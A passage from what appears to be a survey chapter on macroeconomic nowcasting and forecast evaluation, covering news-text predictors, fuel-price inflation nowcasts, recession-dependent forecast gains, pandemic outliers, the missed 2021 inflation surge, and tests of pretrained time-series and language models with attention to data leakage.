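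The case for newspaper text is somewhat stronger. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2022) compared FRED-MD with topics extracted from 22.5 million Dow Jones news articles in a real-time test for the US. The news contained information missing from FRED-MD and was most useful for forecasting consumption, perhaps because newspapers report on household finances, politics and layoffs before spending data appear. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas also found text a useful addition to numerical data in their US nowcasts. In the euro area extension, news indices for small countries improved the results.

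A sensible test of an alternative series is to add it to a model that already includes the surveys, interest rates and share prices available on the same day, and to report the gain in accuracy for each week of the quarter. An average over the quarter can hide that the series helps only at the start. Leakage is a particular risk with such data because search indices can change when the provider draws a new sample, and a text model trained on recent articles may use words that became important only after the forecast date.

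### Nowcasting inflation from fuel prices

Nowcasting inflation requires simpler methods, because much of its monthly variation comes from energy prices that anyone can observe. The Cleveland Fed publishes nowcasts of consumer price inflation every working day, using a model that Edward Knotek and Saeed Zaman described in 2017. The model combines past price indices with daily oil prices and weekly petrol prices.

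Suppose petrol makes up 3.5 percent of consumer spending and its price has risen by 8 percent this month. If all other prices rise at their recent average of 0.2 percent, the nowcast of monthly inflation is 0.035 × 8 + 0.965 × 0.2 = 0.47 percent, and it is updated with each new petrol price.

Knotek and Zaman found that their nowcasts of headline inflation were more accurate than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their nowcasts of consumer price inflation were also more accurate than the Blue Chip consensus, by a margin that grew as the quarter went on. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, their nowcasts were only about as accurate as the Survey's. The model's advantage therefore comes mainly from using fuel prices promptly.

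## Checking whether gains hold in recessions, the pandemic and the inflation surge

Most of the scores so far are averages over ten years or more. A model can have a good average because of a small, steady gain or because of a large gain in a few quarters. A forecaster needs to know which, because the second kind of model may be worse than the benchmark most of the time.

### How two quarters can produce the whole gain

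A simple check is to add up the squared-error differences one quarter at a time. As in the Diebold–Mariano test, let d be the benchmark's squared error minus the model's. The cumulative difference is

C[t] = d[1] + d[2] + … + d[t]

C rises when the model beats the benchmark and falls when it does worse. A sudden jump means one quarter has a large effect on the total. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so a falling line in their charts means the model is beating the benchmark.

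The errors in this table are invented. Quarters 6 and 7 are a recession.

| Quarter | Benchmark error | Model error | d | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.21 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.39 | −1.04 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.29 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.69 | −1.44 |
| 6 | −5.0 | −3.0 | 16.00 | 14.56 |
| 7 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 32.00 | 46.56 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 45.31 |
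| 9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.11 | 45.20 |
| 10 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.44 | 44.76 |

Over all ten quarters, the model has a relative RMSE of 0.59, a 41 percent reduction from the benchmark. Its relative RMSE is 0.46 in the two recession quarters and 1.19 in the other eight, and it was worse than the benchmark in seven of those eight. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for the whole sample is only 1.29 because nearly all the evidence of improvement comes from the two recession quarters.

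### GDP forecasts in expansions and recessions

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, report results separately for recessions and expansions, for forecasts of US output growth that use only data available at each forecast date. Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, gives Chauvet and Potter's test period as 1992–2010 and their benchmark as an AR(2). The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates US business cycles, classifies 11 of those 76 quarters as recessions.

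Forecast errors were larger in recessions than in expansions. No model clearly beat the AR(2) in expansions. In recessions, only the Blue Chip consensus and a two-regime factor model beat it by a statistically significant margin, and the vector autoregressions did worse.

The two-regime model gives the factor a different average growth rate in expansions and recessions, and estimates the probability that the economy is in each. Suppose the averages for output growth are 3 and −2 percent. If the probability of recession rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the forecast falls from 2.5 to −1.5 percent. An AR(2) forecast can fall that far only after GDP has fallen.

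Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York Fed Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, applied the same split to the New York Fed's earlier nowcast, which the bank suspended in 2021. He also compared it with simple forecasts, which the bank's own papers had not done. The test covers 2002Q1–2020Q2, with 21 weekly nowcasts for each quarter. The nowcasts from 2016 onwards are live, and the New York Fed reconstructed the earlier ones from old data vintages. The table gives the nowcast's MSE divided by the MSE of a forecast that uses the historical mean of GDP growth since 1970, both scored on BEA's second estimate.

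| Weeks before the advance GDP release | Expansions (65 quarters) | 2007Q4–2009Q2 (7) | 2002–2019 (72) | 2002Q1–2020Q2 (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

In expansions, the nowcast did worse than a constant mean forecast until about four weeks before the GDP release, and then only matched it. In the 2007–09 recession it was far more accurate, with a final-week RMSE of 1.5 percentage points over those seven quarters, compared with 5.4 for the mean. The average final-week cut in MSE for 2002–2019, 55 percent, therefore overstates the gain in expansions and understates it in the recession. The expansion result changes only a little with the choice of GDP release. In the final week, the nowcast's MSE was 9 percent below the mean's on the advance estimate and 4 percent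 above it on BEA's third estimate.

The second quarter of 2020 reverses the ranking of the nowcast and the mean 20 weeks ahead. Up to the end of 2019, the nowcast's squared errors at that distance add up to about 58 more than the mean's. The first two quarters of 2020 then add about 143 in the nowcast's favour, almost all from the second quarter, although the early nowcasts for that quarter did not predict a deep recession. GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7 percent, so a forecast of 1 percent growth has a squared error of 1,069 and a forecast of 3 percent has 1,204. Neither forecast would have been useful, but the difference of 135 is larger than the nowcast's total deficit over the previous 72 quarters.

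The spring quarter of 2020 also makes data that arrive close to the release look harmful. In the sample ending in 2019, the nowcast's mean squared error fell from 2.71 seven weeks before the release to 2.17 in the release week. In the full sample, it rose from 3.68 to 6.77 over the same period, because the nowcast for spring 2020 was very close to the outcome at first and then became too optimistic.

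Separating expansions from recessions also affects the choice of benchmark. Over 2002–2019 as a whole, an AR(2) had a lower MSE than the historical mean, 4.35 against 4.78. In expansions, which make up most quarters, its MSE was 19 percent higher than the mean's, so the mean is the harder benchmark to beat.

Other models show a similar pattern. Siliverstovs's 2017 paper examined a mixed-frequency regression that Andrea Carriero and co-authors developed using 12 monthly indicators. Over 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, most of the model's advantage over simple benchmarks came from the 14 recession quarters. In recessions, it also forecast better than an average of 12 models with one indicator each. The averaged forecasts badly underestimated the depth of the 2008–09 recession.

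Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, extended the test from GDP to 216 series in FRED-QD, forecasting one, two and four quarters ahead from 1985 to 2018. For most series, a factor model was significantly better than an autoregression in recessions but not in expansions. For at least two-thirds of the series, the full-sample score overstated the factor model's performance in expansions. For forecasts h quarters ahead, Siliverstovs and Wochner counted the h − 1 quarters after each recession as part of it, because growth over the past four quarters stays low for some time after a recession ends.

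Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, used real-time data on other national accounts aggregates, such as consumption, to forecast GDP growth. They also found the largest improvements in recessions, but reported modest improvements in expansions too.

### The fall in predictability after the mid-1980s

In *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) used 131 monthly US series and three common statistical methods to forecast several measures of inflation and real activity. From the mid-1980s, all three methods lost much of their advantage over naive forecasts, as did the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The staff and the survey respondents could use judgement, so a poor choice of statistical model cannot be the whole explanation.

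A 2007 version of the paper traces the change to particular predictors. Real activity, above all housing, stopped predicting inflation, and the term spread (the gap between long and short interest rates) stopped predicting real activity. This fits the factor and ridge results for the same decades, in which the second factor still tracked spreads but no longer helped forecast output.

A calmer economy can lower relative accuracy even if the forecaster does nothing wrong. Suppose a target is the sum of a part that the panel can predict and noise with a variance of 1. The best possible relative RMSE against the historical mean is

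√(1/(1 + variance of the predictable part))

If that variance falls from 2 to 0.25, the best possible ratio rises from 0.58 to 0.89, because the benchmark's errors shrink while the best possible forecast's errors stay the same size.

Predictability may have fallen partly because recessions, when large panels help most, became rarer. The US had four recessions between 1970 and 1984 but only two, both mild, between 1985 and 2006. The gains that Siliverstovs and Wochner found in recessions all date from after 1984, which suggests that large panels had not permanently lost their value. Averages for 1985–2006 are still a reasonable guide to how a panel model performs in a long expansion.

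### Whether a gain confined to recessions is worth having

Nobody knows at the start of a quarter whether a recession has begun. The NBER did not announce until December 2008 that one had started a year earlier. A model that is slightly less accurate in normal quarters but much more accurate in bad ones therefore works like insurance, and the New York Fed figures are enough to calculate the trade-off.

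Ten weeks before the release, the nowcast's MSE was 0.62 higher than the mean's in expansions and 20.9 lower in the 2007–09 recession. With these differences, the nowcast has the lower average squared error if more than 0.62/(0.62 + 20.9), or 2.9 percent, of quarters are in recession. The actual share in 2002–2019 was 10 percent. Twenty weeks ahead, the nowcast's MSE was 1.58 higher in expansions and 6.6 lower in the recession, which raises the break-even share to 19 percent, so the mean was the better choice on average. A central bank that worries most about recessions would choose the nowcast ten weeks ahead. A firm that sets production every quarter and can absorb an occasional large miss might prefer the mean.

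Chauvet and Potter conclude that forecasters should consider separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes, which requires deciding when to switch. A more gradual alternative is to average the nowcast with the historical mean, giving the mean most of the weight early in the quarter and less as data arrive. Forecasters could also raise the weight on the panel model when credit spreads widen or business surveys fall sharply, provided this rule passes an out-of-sample test.

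A forecaster can also score well in recessions by always predicting low growth. Suppose growth is 3 percent in expansions and −3 percent in recessions. A forecaster who always predicts 0 has a squared error of 9 in a recession, compared with 30.25 for one who always predicts 2.5. In expansions the squared errors are 9 and 0.25. Results for recessions alone would favour the first forecaster, although always predicting 0 takes no skill. Researchers should therefore report results for both recessions and expansions, and also split the sample by something known on the forecast date, such as whether a survey index was below its recession threshold.

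### What a few months of 2020 do to the coefficients

Extreme observations distort the model's estimates as well as its forecast accuracy score. In OLS, a month's influence is proportional to the square of its predictor, so a month whose predictor is 70 times the normal size counts 4,900 times as much as a normal month.

Take an AR(1) for monthly payroll growth, measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose that in 700 ordinary months the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and a persistence of 0.6. Growth is then 14 points below average in one month, 2 points above in the next, and back to average after that. The coefficient is the sum of each month's value times the next month's, divided by the sum of squares:

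- ordinary months only: 16.8/28 = 0.60
- with the two extreme months: (16.8 − 28)/(28 + 196 + 4) = −0.05

Including those two months removes the persistence otherwise found in 58 years of data, so weak job growth this month would not lower a 2026 forecast for next month. The standard deviation of the residuals also rises from 0.16 to 0.57 points, which would make the forecast bands about three and a half times as wide as normal conditions justify.

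Principal components are also sensitive to extreme months. If payrolls, hours and output all collapse in one month, that month can largely determine the first factor's loadings.

### Ways to treat the pandemic months

The easiest remedy is to drop the extreme months, which restores the coefficient to 0.60 in the example. The forecaster has to drop every row in which an extreme month appears, as an outcome or as a predictor. In a direct regression for 12-month growth with four monthly lags, April 2020 alone affects 16 rows. Dropping suits a forecaster who has a long sample and wants a point forecast for ordinary conditions. But it makes density forecasts too narrow, because it removes the evidence that such months can happen.

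Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed keeping the months and scaling their variance. In their vector autoregression, the errors of month t are s[t] times as large as usual. The scale is 1 before March 2020, takes a separate estimated value in each of March, April and May, and then decays:

s = 1 + (s[May] − 1) × ρ^j, j months after May

Estimation divides each row by its s, so extreme rows have very little influence. If the scales in the payroll example match the size of the errors, about 65 for the rebound and 7.5 for the month after it, the coefficient is again 0.60. Unlike dropping the extreme months, scaling also widens the forecast bands. With s[May] = 11 and ρ = 0.8, errors three months later are still about six times their normal size, so forecasts made that summer have much wider bands than usual. Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping the months was acceptable for estimating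 coefficients but greatly understated the uncertainty of forecasts. Their method suits a crisis with a known starting date and has to be adapted for the next crisis.

Serena Ng, a co-creator of FRED-MD, treats the pandemic as a new kind of shock rather than an extreme draw of the usual ones. Ng removes the effect of indicators such as cases, hospitalisations and deaths from each series and estimates the model on what is left. The estimated responses to ordinary economic shocks then looked much as they had before 2020. The approach is good for estimating factors or studying how the economy works. A forecaster who uses it during a pandemic also has to forecast the virus and assume that a given number of hospital admissions keeps the same economic effect after people adapt and vaccines arrive.

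A model with heavy-tailed errors needs no dates. It replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, under which large errors are less surprising. For a single series with ν degrees of freedom, an error of z standard deviations receives a weight of

(ν + 1)/(ν + z²)

With ν = 4, the weight is 1.25 for no error, 0.63 for an error of two standard deviations and 0.001 for an error of 65 standard deviations. Estimation alternates between computing the weights and re-estimating the coefficients. In the payroll example, it gives about 0.59.

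Arashi tested this protection in a simulation by moving one value up to 30 standard deviations away. The error in the estimated coefficients rose from 0.38 to 0.66 when the model assumed normal errors, but stayed near 0.47 when it assumed t errors, so the t model was less accurate until the outlier became large. In Arashi's same-month regression on FRED-MD data, assuming t errors lowered the squared prediction error by only about 1 percent.

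A more serious drawback is that heavy tails also reduce the weight on ordinary recessions, when panels have been most useful. The weights in that regression were lowest in 2020–21 and in the 2008 financial crisis, and 136 of 776 months had a weight below 0.5. A forecaster who thinks 2020 was unique but 2008 was not should scale or drop the pandemic months explicitly. Heavy tails are better suited to scattered outliers such as strikes, hurricanes and data errors.

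### The missed inflation of 2021

Forecasts failed differently in the inflation surge because the unusual months came after the forecast date, so no treatment of the estimation sample could remove them. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) reran the forecasts on the January 2021 vintage of FRED-MD, which has data through December 2020. Each method forecast monthly consumer price inflation, at an annual rate, for all 12 months of 2021 without updating.

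The machine-learning group consisted of ridge, lasso, elastic net, a random forest and a neural network with three hidden layers of 400 units. Each model used four lags of about 128 series, eight principal components and inflation itself. The main benchmark was an ARMA(1,1), which is an AR(1) that also uses the latest forecast error. The table adds the RMSE of the 12 monthly forecasts, calculated from the published paths.

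| Forecast | Average for 2021 (%) | Monthly RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 6.93 | – |
| ARMA, 1960–2020 data | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Average of the five machine-learning models | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| Two-regime autoregression | 3.29 | 4.6 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| ARMA plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| ARMA plus its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
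| ARMA, 1973–80 data | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| ARMA, months weighted by similar oil-price growth | 7.82 | 2.4 |

The large panel made the forecast slightly worse, and models designed to adapt did no better. The two-regime model assigned almost no probability to high inflation because the latest data were calm, and the drifting coefficients moved in the wrong direction after the weak prices of 2020. Human forecasters also missed the surge. In February 2021, respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected 2.5 percent inflation for the year.

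Stevanović blames the composition of the sample. Long-run average inflation in the ARMA model is the constant divided by one minus the persistence. On the full sample this is 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5 percent, and the forecast stays close to that. Estimating the same model only on 1973–80, a period of oil shocks, raises the average to 0.83/(1 − 0.90) = 8.3 percent, so the forecast climbs through the year.

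Household surveys show a similar contrast. In February 2021, respondents over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, expected inflation of 4.0 percent over the next year, compared with 3.0 percent among those under 40. Older respondents also expected higher inflation before 2020, but the gap was smaller.

Judged by the monthly errors, re-estimating on 1973–80 is more convincing than adding the errors of 1978–79. Adding those errors came within 0.1 points of the annual average, but only because large misses cancelled out. That method forecast 4.75 percent for June, when inflation was 10.11 percent, and 8.28 percent for August, when inflation was 3.41 percent. Re-estimating was also closest to the outcome for five of eight other price indices, including core consumer prices, for which it forecast 5.31 percent and the outcome was 5.34 percent.

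### How far the 1970s explanation holds

The remedies' results depend on which episode the forecaster picks. Of 56 alternative estimation windows, 34 produced forecasts of average 2021 inflation between 5.5 and 8.5 percent, all well above the plain ARMA forecast. Error corrections based on 1977–79 also did well, but those based on 1974–75 produced a negative inflation forecast for 2021, because inflation had fallen in the recession that followed the first oil shock.

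Stevanović also tried the method on 1979, using the first oil shock as the precedent. Inflation was 12.45 percent. The plain ARMA model forecast 8.00 percent, the error correction 12.92 and the re-estimated model 9.08. Weighting by oil prices gave 7.71, less accurate than the plain model, because oil prices were not rising fast at the end of 1978. This weighting, the most automatic of the remedies, therefore failed one of its two main tests. For core consumer prices in 2021, it gave a forecast of only 2.21 percent, about the same as the plain model's.

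The test may also have benefited from hindsight. Stevanović reports using the 1970s comparison in May 2021, before most forecasters raised the alarm but five months after the test's forecast date. One of the warning signs cited for December 2020 is the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which the bank first published in January 2022.

Both tests also concern years in which inflation surged, so they leave out the errors a false alarm would cause. If inflation in 2021 had been 2 percent, the squared error of the 1973–80 forecast would have been 17.6, compared with 2.3 for the plain ARMA. With actual inflation, the squared errors were 0.5 and 11.6. Switching fully to the 1973–80 model would have reduced the expected squared error only for a forecaster who put the probability of a surge above 58 percent. A forecaster who put it at 30 percent could have given the 1973–80 forecast a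 weight of 30 percent and the ARMA 70 percent. The resulting forecast of 4.3 percent would still have been too low, but higher than most forecasts at the time.

The precedent also doesn't show when inflation would fall. The oil-weighted model has a long-run average of 14 percent, and its forecast was still rising at the end of 2021. Actual annual inflation peaked in mid-2022 and was back near 3 percent a year later.

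The evidence that functional form mattered little is weaker than the evidence about the sample. Stevanović re-estimated only small univariate models on data from the 1970s, and reports the five machine-learning models as one average, which could hide a good individual forecast. Results for different methods vary more across studies that update their forecasts every month. Random forests, for example, have a mixed record since 2020. Stevanović also cites work by Ricardo Reis in which a Phillips curve with household expectations tracks inflation well over 2021–24.

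These results measure something different, because an updating model's data include the start of the surge. In Stevanović's updated forecasts, the machine-learning models predicted higher inflation from the May 2021 vintage onwards, but only for the next few months, and they still predicted a quick return to low inflation after that. The plain ARMA's forecasts never went much above 5 percent, even in September.

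## Comparing pretrained and language models with the standard tools

Forecasters have to estimate a factor model or a ridge regression on their own panel before using it. A time-series foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large collection of other series, so it can forecast a new series from its history without being estimated again. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Forecasters have also started asking language models with web search for the next inflation or GDP figure.

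### How a pretrained model forecasts a series it was not fitted to

An ordinary model uses the history x twice, first to estimate its parameters and then to forecast. A foundation model uses it once:

forecast = g(x, θ)

The developers estimated the parameters θ on other data, and θ stays fixed, so the forecast can adapt to the new series only through x. Economists call this "zero-shot" forecasting. It takes four steps:

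1. Rescale the history, so that series in different units look alike.
2. Divide it into tokens, the pieces that the network processes. The original Chronos replaces each value with one of a fixed set of bins, which loses some precision. TimesFM and Moirai group consecutive values into patches.
3. Combine the tokens. Most of these models are transformers, in which the weight on each past token depends on the history itself.
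4. Convert the output, usually a set of quantiles, back to the original units.

Fixed parameters can give different forecasting rules for different series. Suppose half the training series are pure noise, for which the best forecast is 0, and the other half are persistent, for which the best forecast is 0.8 times the last value. All are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast for a new series weights the two rules by how probable each type is, given its history.

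| History | Probability that the series is persistent | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1.0, −0.5, 0.3, 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Both histories end at 1.1, but the forecasts differ by a factor of six. A network trained to minimise squared error on many such series should come close to these forecasts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, warn that the theory behind this Bayesian interpretation relies on assumptions that a single, drifting economic series may not meet.

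The method also depends on having training data that include series like the new one. According to a Bank for International Settlements presentation (BIS, 2026), about 60 percent of Moirai's training data concern energy, 18 percent transport and only 0.1 percent economics and finance.

Results on general benchmarks do not carry over to macroeconomics. Chen and Wang report scores on GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 forecasting tasks from many fields. Relative to a forecast that repeats the last season's value, Chronos-2 had a quantile loss of 0.485, compared with 0.912 for an automatically chosen ARIMA model, which forecasts from past values and past errors. That is a 47 percent reduction, but Chronos-2's typical gains on FRED-MD are about 2 percent. Seasonality may explain the difference, since electricity and traffic have strong daily and weekly cycles, while most macroeconomic series have already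 been seasonally adjusted.

### Two kinds of leakage

A historical test of a pretrained model can be misleading even if the researcher gives the model only data from before the forecast date, because its parameters may contain information from after that date. This can happen in two ways.

The first is that the training data include the outcomes. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024) found in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* that the developers of three of the models they tested, including Moirai, list a large part of FRED-MD among their training data. Even a little memorisation can distort a test. Suppose a model is exactly as accurate as an AR(1), except that it reproduces one outcome in twenty from memory. Its relative RMSE is √0.95, or about 0.975, which looks like a modest but useful gain. The distortion is larger if the memorised months are from a crisis, when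 the benchmark's errors are largest.

The second problem is that the model learned from revised data. Its training data contain final figures for employment or output that nobody had at the time of the forecast. Leaving the test outcomes out of the training data does not solve this.

Chen and Wang point out that training on related series, or on earlier values of the target, is not leakage. They recommend testing on outcomes published after the model's documented training cutoff. This guards against memorised outcomes only if the documented cutoff is correct, and few outside researchers can audit a model's full training data.

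### A first comparison on revised data

Carriero and his co-authors tested six families of foundation models on 120 FRED-MD series for 1985–2019, without removing either kind of leakage. The table gives each model's RMSE relative to an AR(1), for the median series and for its worst series. The figures come from the August 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | Median, h = 1 | Worst, h = 1 | Median, h = 12 | Worst, h = 12 |
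|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.158 | 0.999 | 1.162 |
| Factor-augmented regression | 0.965 | 1.103 | 0.999 | 1.125 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 1.086 | 0.993 | 1.083 |
| Moirai (large) | 0.999 | 1.436 | 1.001 | 1.324 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.482 | 1.001 | 1.440 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.531 | 1.063 | 1.515 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 7.271 | 1.009 | 2.431 |

Carriero and colleagues conclude that the econometric models are more stable and that foundation models sometimes produce unreasonable forecasts. This is true of most foundation models but not of Chronos, which had the lowest median error and the smallest worst-case error at both horizons. A year ahead, no model improved on the AR(1) by as much as 1 percent for the median series. Fine-tuning, or further training on data from the field of interest, did not improve the forecasts much.

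They also tried a hybrid that adds a Bayesian VAR's forecast to a foundation model's forecast of the VAR's error, based on its past errors. If the VAR predicts growth of 2.0 percent and the foundation model predicts an error of 0.3 points, the hybrid forecast is 2.3 percent. With Moirai, the hybrid's median ratio one month ahead was 0.973 and its worst was 1.139, so the VAR prevented Moirai's largest failures. But Chronos alone and the factor regression both had lower medians at that horizon, and a year ahead the hybrid did no better than the VAR. Leakage could also explain any gain from the foundation model.

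### MACROCAST and its real-time test

The same three economists then built a model that avoids both kinds of leakage. MACROCAST has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, so they could afford to retrain it for every data vintage. Training has two stages:

1. Train the network once on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden breaks and isolated spikes. This took 28 hours on one graphics processor.
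2. For each monthly vintage of FRED-MD, estimate factor models, Bayesian VARs and autoregressions on that vintage alone and simulate artificial panels from them. Add panels made by rearranging blocks of months from the same vintage. Fine-tune the network on all 2,100 panels, which takes nine minutes.

Neither stage uses figures published after the forecast date. A little hindsight remains, because researchers working in 2026 knew about the breaks and spikes of the previous 25 years when they chose the artificial series. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib and Tan, 2025) uses a related method, training a network on millions of panels simulated from a theoretical model of the economy.

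Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 series, using vintages from August 1999 to December 2024 and excluding forecasts for January to June 2020. The horizon h = 0 is the month the vintage appeared, and the data normally end one month earlier. The table gives the median relative RMSE against an AR(1).

| Model | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
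| Factor-augmented regression | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2.0 (small) | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST had the lowest median at every horizon from one month ahead, tying with Chronos-2 at six months. The differences were very small. One month ahead, its median was less than 1 percent below the factor regression's, and a year ahead it improved on the AR(1) by half a percent.

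Its consistency across series is more impressive than its average performance. One month ahead, it beat the AR(1) for 86 percent of the series, and only about 1 percent had a ratio above 1.10. A year ahead, it still beat the AR(1) for about 75 percent of the series, while the Bayesian VAR did so for 17 percent. At that horizon, the econometric models had ratios above 1.10 for roughly a quarter of the series.

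The factor model labeled "DFM" in the paper is a factor-augmented regression with up to eight principal components. When the latest month's value is missing, it repeats the previous one. The results therefore don't apply to a dynamic factor model with a Kalman filter, such as the New York Fed's.

The medians also hide large differences between series.

| Series and horizon | Bayesian VAR | Factor regression | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
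|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment, h = 1 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Payroll employment, h = 12 | 1.042 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Industrial production, h = 1 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Unemployment rate, h = 1 | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Federal funds rate, h = 1 | 1.557 | 1.576 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| Federal funds rate, h = 12 | 1.126 | 1.038 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

MACROCAST was clearly the best model for payrolls, with a one-month-ahead RMSE 25 percent below the AR(1)'s. It was the worst of the four for unemployment at that horizon, and both econometric models beat it for industrial production.

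The factor regression forecast the federal funds rate poorly, with a ratio of 1.576, which means its mean squared error was about two and a half times the AR(1)'s. Carriero and colleagues attribute the Bayesian VAR's similarly poor forecasts to the use of monthly changes in the rate instead of its level. That can't be the full explanation if the AR(1) used the same changes. The rate hardly moved during the years it was near zero, so a model that kept using other series to predict changes would have kept making errors. A forecaster who uses a factor model for the rest of the panel should use a simpler rule for this series.

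MACROCAST's gains came mostly in the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and in 2016–19, and it forecast the federal funds rate much better than MACROCAST during the steady rate increases of 2022–23. Factor models show the same pattern, so pretraining has not removed the dependence of forecast gains on a few unusual periods.

### Why an AR(1) is a low bar

An AR(1) uses only the latest month, so it can't separate a persistent trend from monthly noise.

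Suppose the trend and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the trend has a monthly persistence of 0.95. The AR(1) coefficient is then 0.95 × 1/2 = 0.475. An iterated AR(1) forecast for two months past the latest observation, which corresponds to h = 1 in the MACROCAST test, has an expected squared error of 1.69. A Kalman filter that estimates the trend from all past months has an expected squared error of 1.38. Its RMSE relative to the AR(1) is therefore 0.90, although it uses neither a panel nor a neural network. At h = 12, the relative RMSE is 0.95.

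Payroll growth behaves roughly like this, so an autoregression with more lags would probably achieve a good part of the gain on payrolls, though probably not all of it, because the Bayesian VAR also uses several lags and its ratio was 0.855.

The benchmark may have the same weakness for housing. A year ahead, Chronos-2 had a median ratio of 0.762 for the ten housing series, far better than MACROCAST's 0.921. Chronos-2 may have a better rule for housing, or its training data may have included the housing bust. A comparison with a longer autoregression would show how much of the gain comes from the weak benchmark rather than from either of these.

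The study also doesn't compare MACROCAST with an equal-weight average of the forecasts from the AR(1), the Bayesian VAR and the factor regression. MACROCAST learns largely from data simulated by models of these three types, so it may work partly as a flexible way of combining them. Comparing it with a plain average is the natural way to check whether the network adds anything.

### Results from other pretrained models

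Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. In Carriero and colleagues' account of that study, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average and its lead was largest in crises. The test did not rule out leakage, and memorised outcomes would help most in crises. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample usually made its forecasts worse.

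*BISTRO* (2026) describes a version of Moirai that the Bank for International Settlements fine-tuned on its own macroeconomic data for many countries. The bank kept 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24 out of the training sample and forecast annual consumer price inflation in those years. BISTRO improved on an AR(1) in most cases. For the United States, it did no better one month ahead, but its advantage grew with the horizon. Results for advanced economies outside the US and the euro area were mixed.

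As with random cross-validation, overlapping annual rates put some of the same price changes in both the training and test data. The inflation rate for June 1996, for example, includes price changes from the second half of 1995. The article's best-known example is the 2021 inflation surge. Starting from June 2021, BISTRO forecast that the surge would persist, while the AR(1) model forecast a return to the average. That period is not among the four held-out windows, so the example is weaker evidence unless the developers trained a separate version of BISTRO for it.

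*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) reports that Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai matched or beat the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's factor and boosting models in forecasting GDP. The bank made its forecasts in real time, whereas the foundation models apparently received published histories that may include later revisions.

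A more recent paper, *Chronos-2* (2026), covers the components of German consumer prices in 2021–25. When the Chronos-2 model forecast each component from its own past values, it was only about as accurate as standard automatic methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

### Language-model agents scored before publication

Leakage is worse for language models, because their training text includes news reports of past figures. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici (2024) found that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons, but they tested it on historical data. Telling a model to ignore everything after a given date only partly prevents leakage.

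*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by recording nowcasts before the official figures came out. Its benchmark, LiveMacroEval, covers 16 US indicators, including GDP, payrolls, consumer prices and housing starts. Four language-model agents, which can decide to search the web, produced a new estimate every hour. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all from 2025. The main test covers figures released from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

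The main comparison is with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of professional economists just before a release. To combine indicators measured in different units, Zhao and colleagues weight them by their effect on share prices:

1. Divide the gap between the agent's nowcast and the consensus by the typical size of that indicator's surprises.
2. Multiply by the indicator's usual effect on S&P 500 futures, estimated on 2,163 release times from 2010 to October 2025. A typical upward surprise in consumer prices, for example, lowers share prices by 0.11 percent.
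3. Compare the result with the actual price change from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it.

With SS for the sum of squared errors in predicting the price changes, the score is

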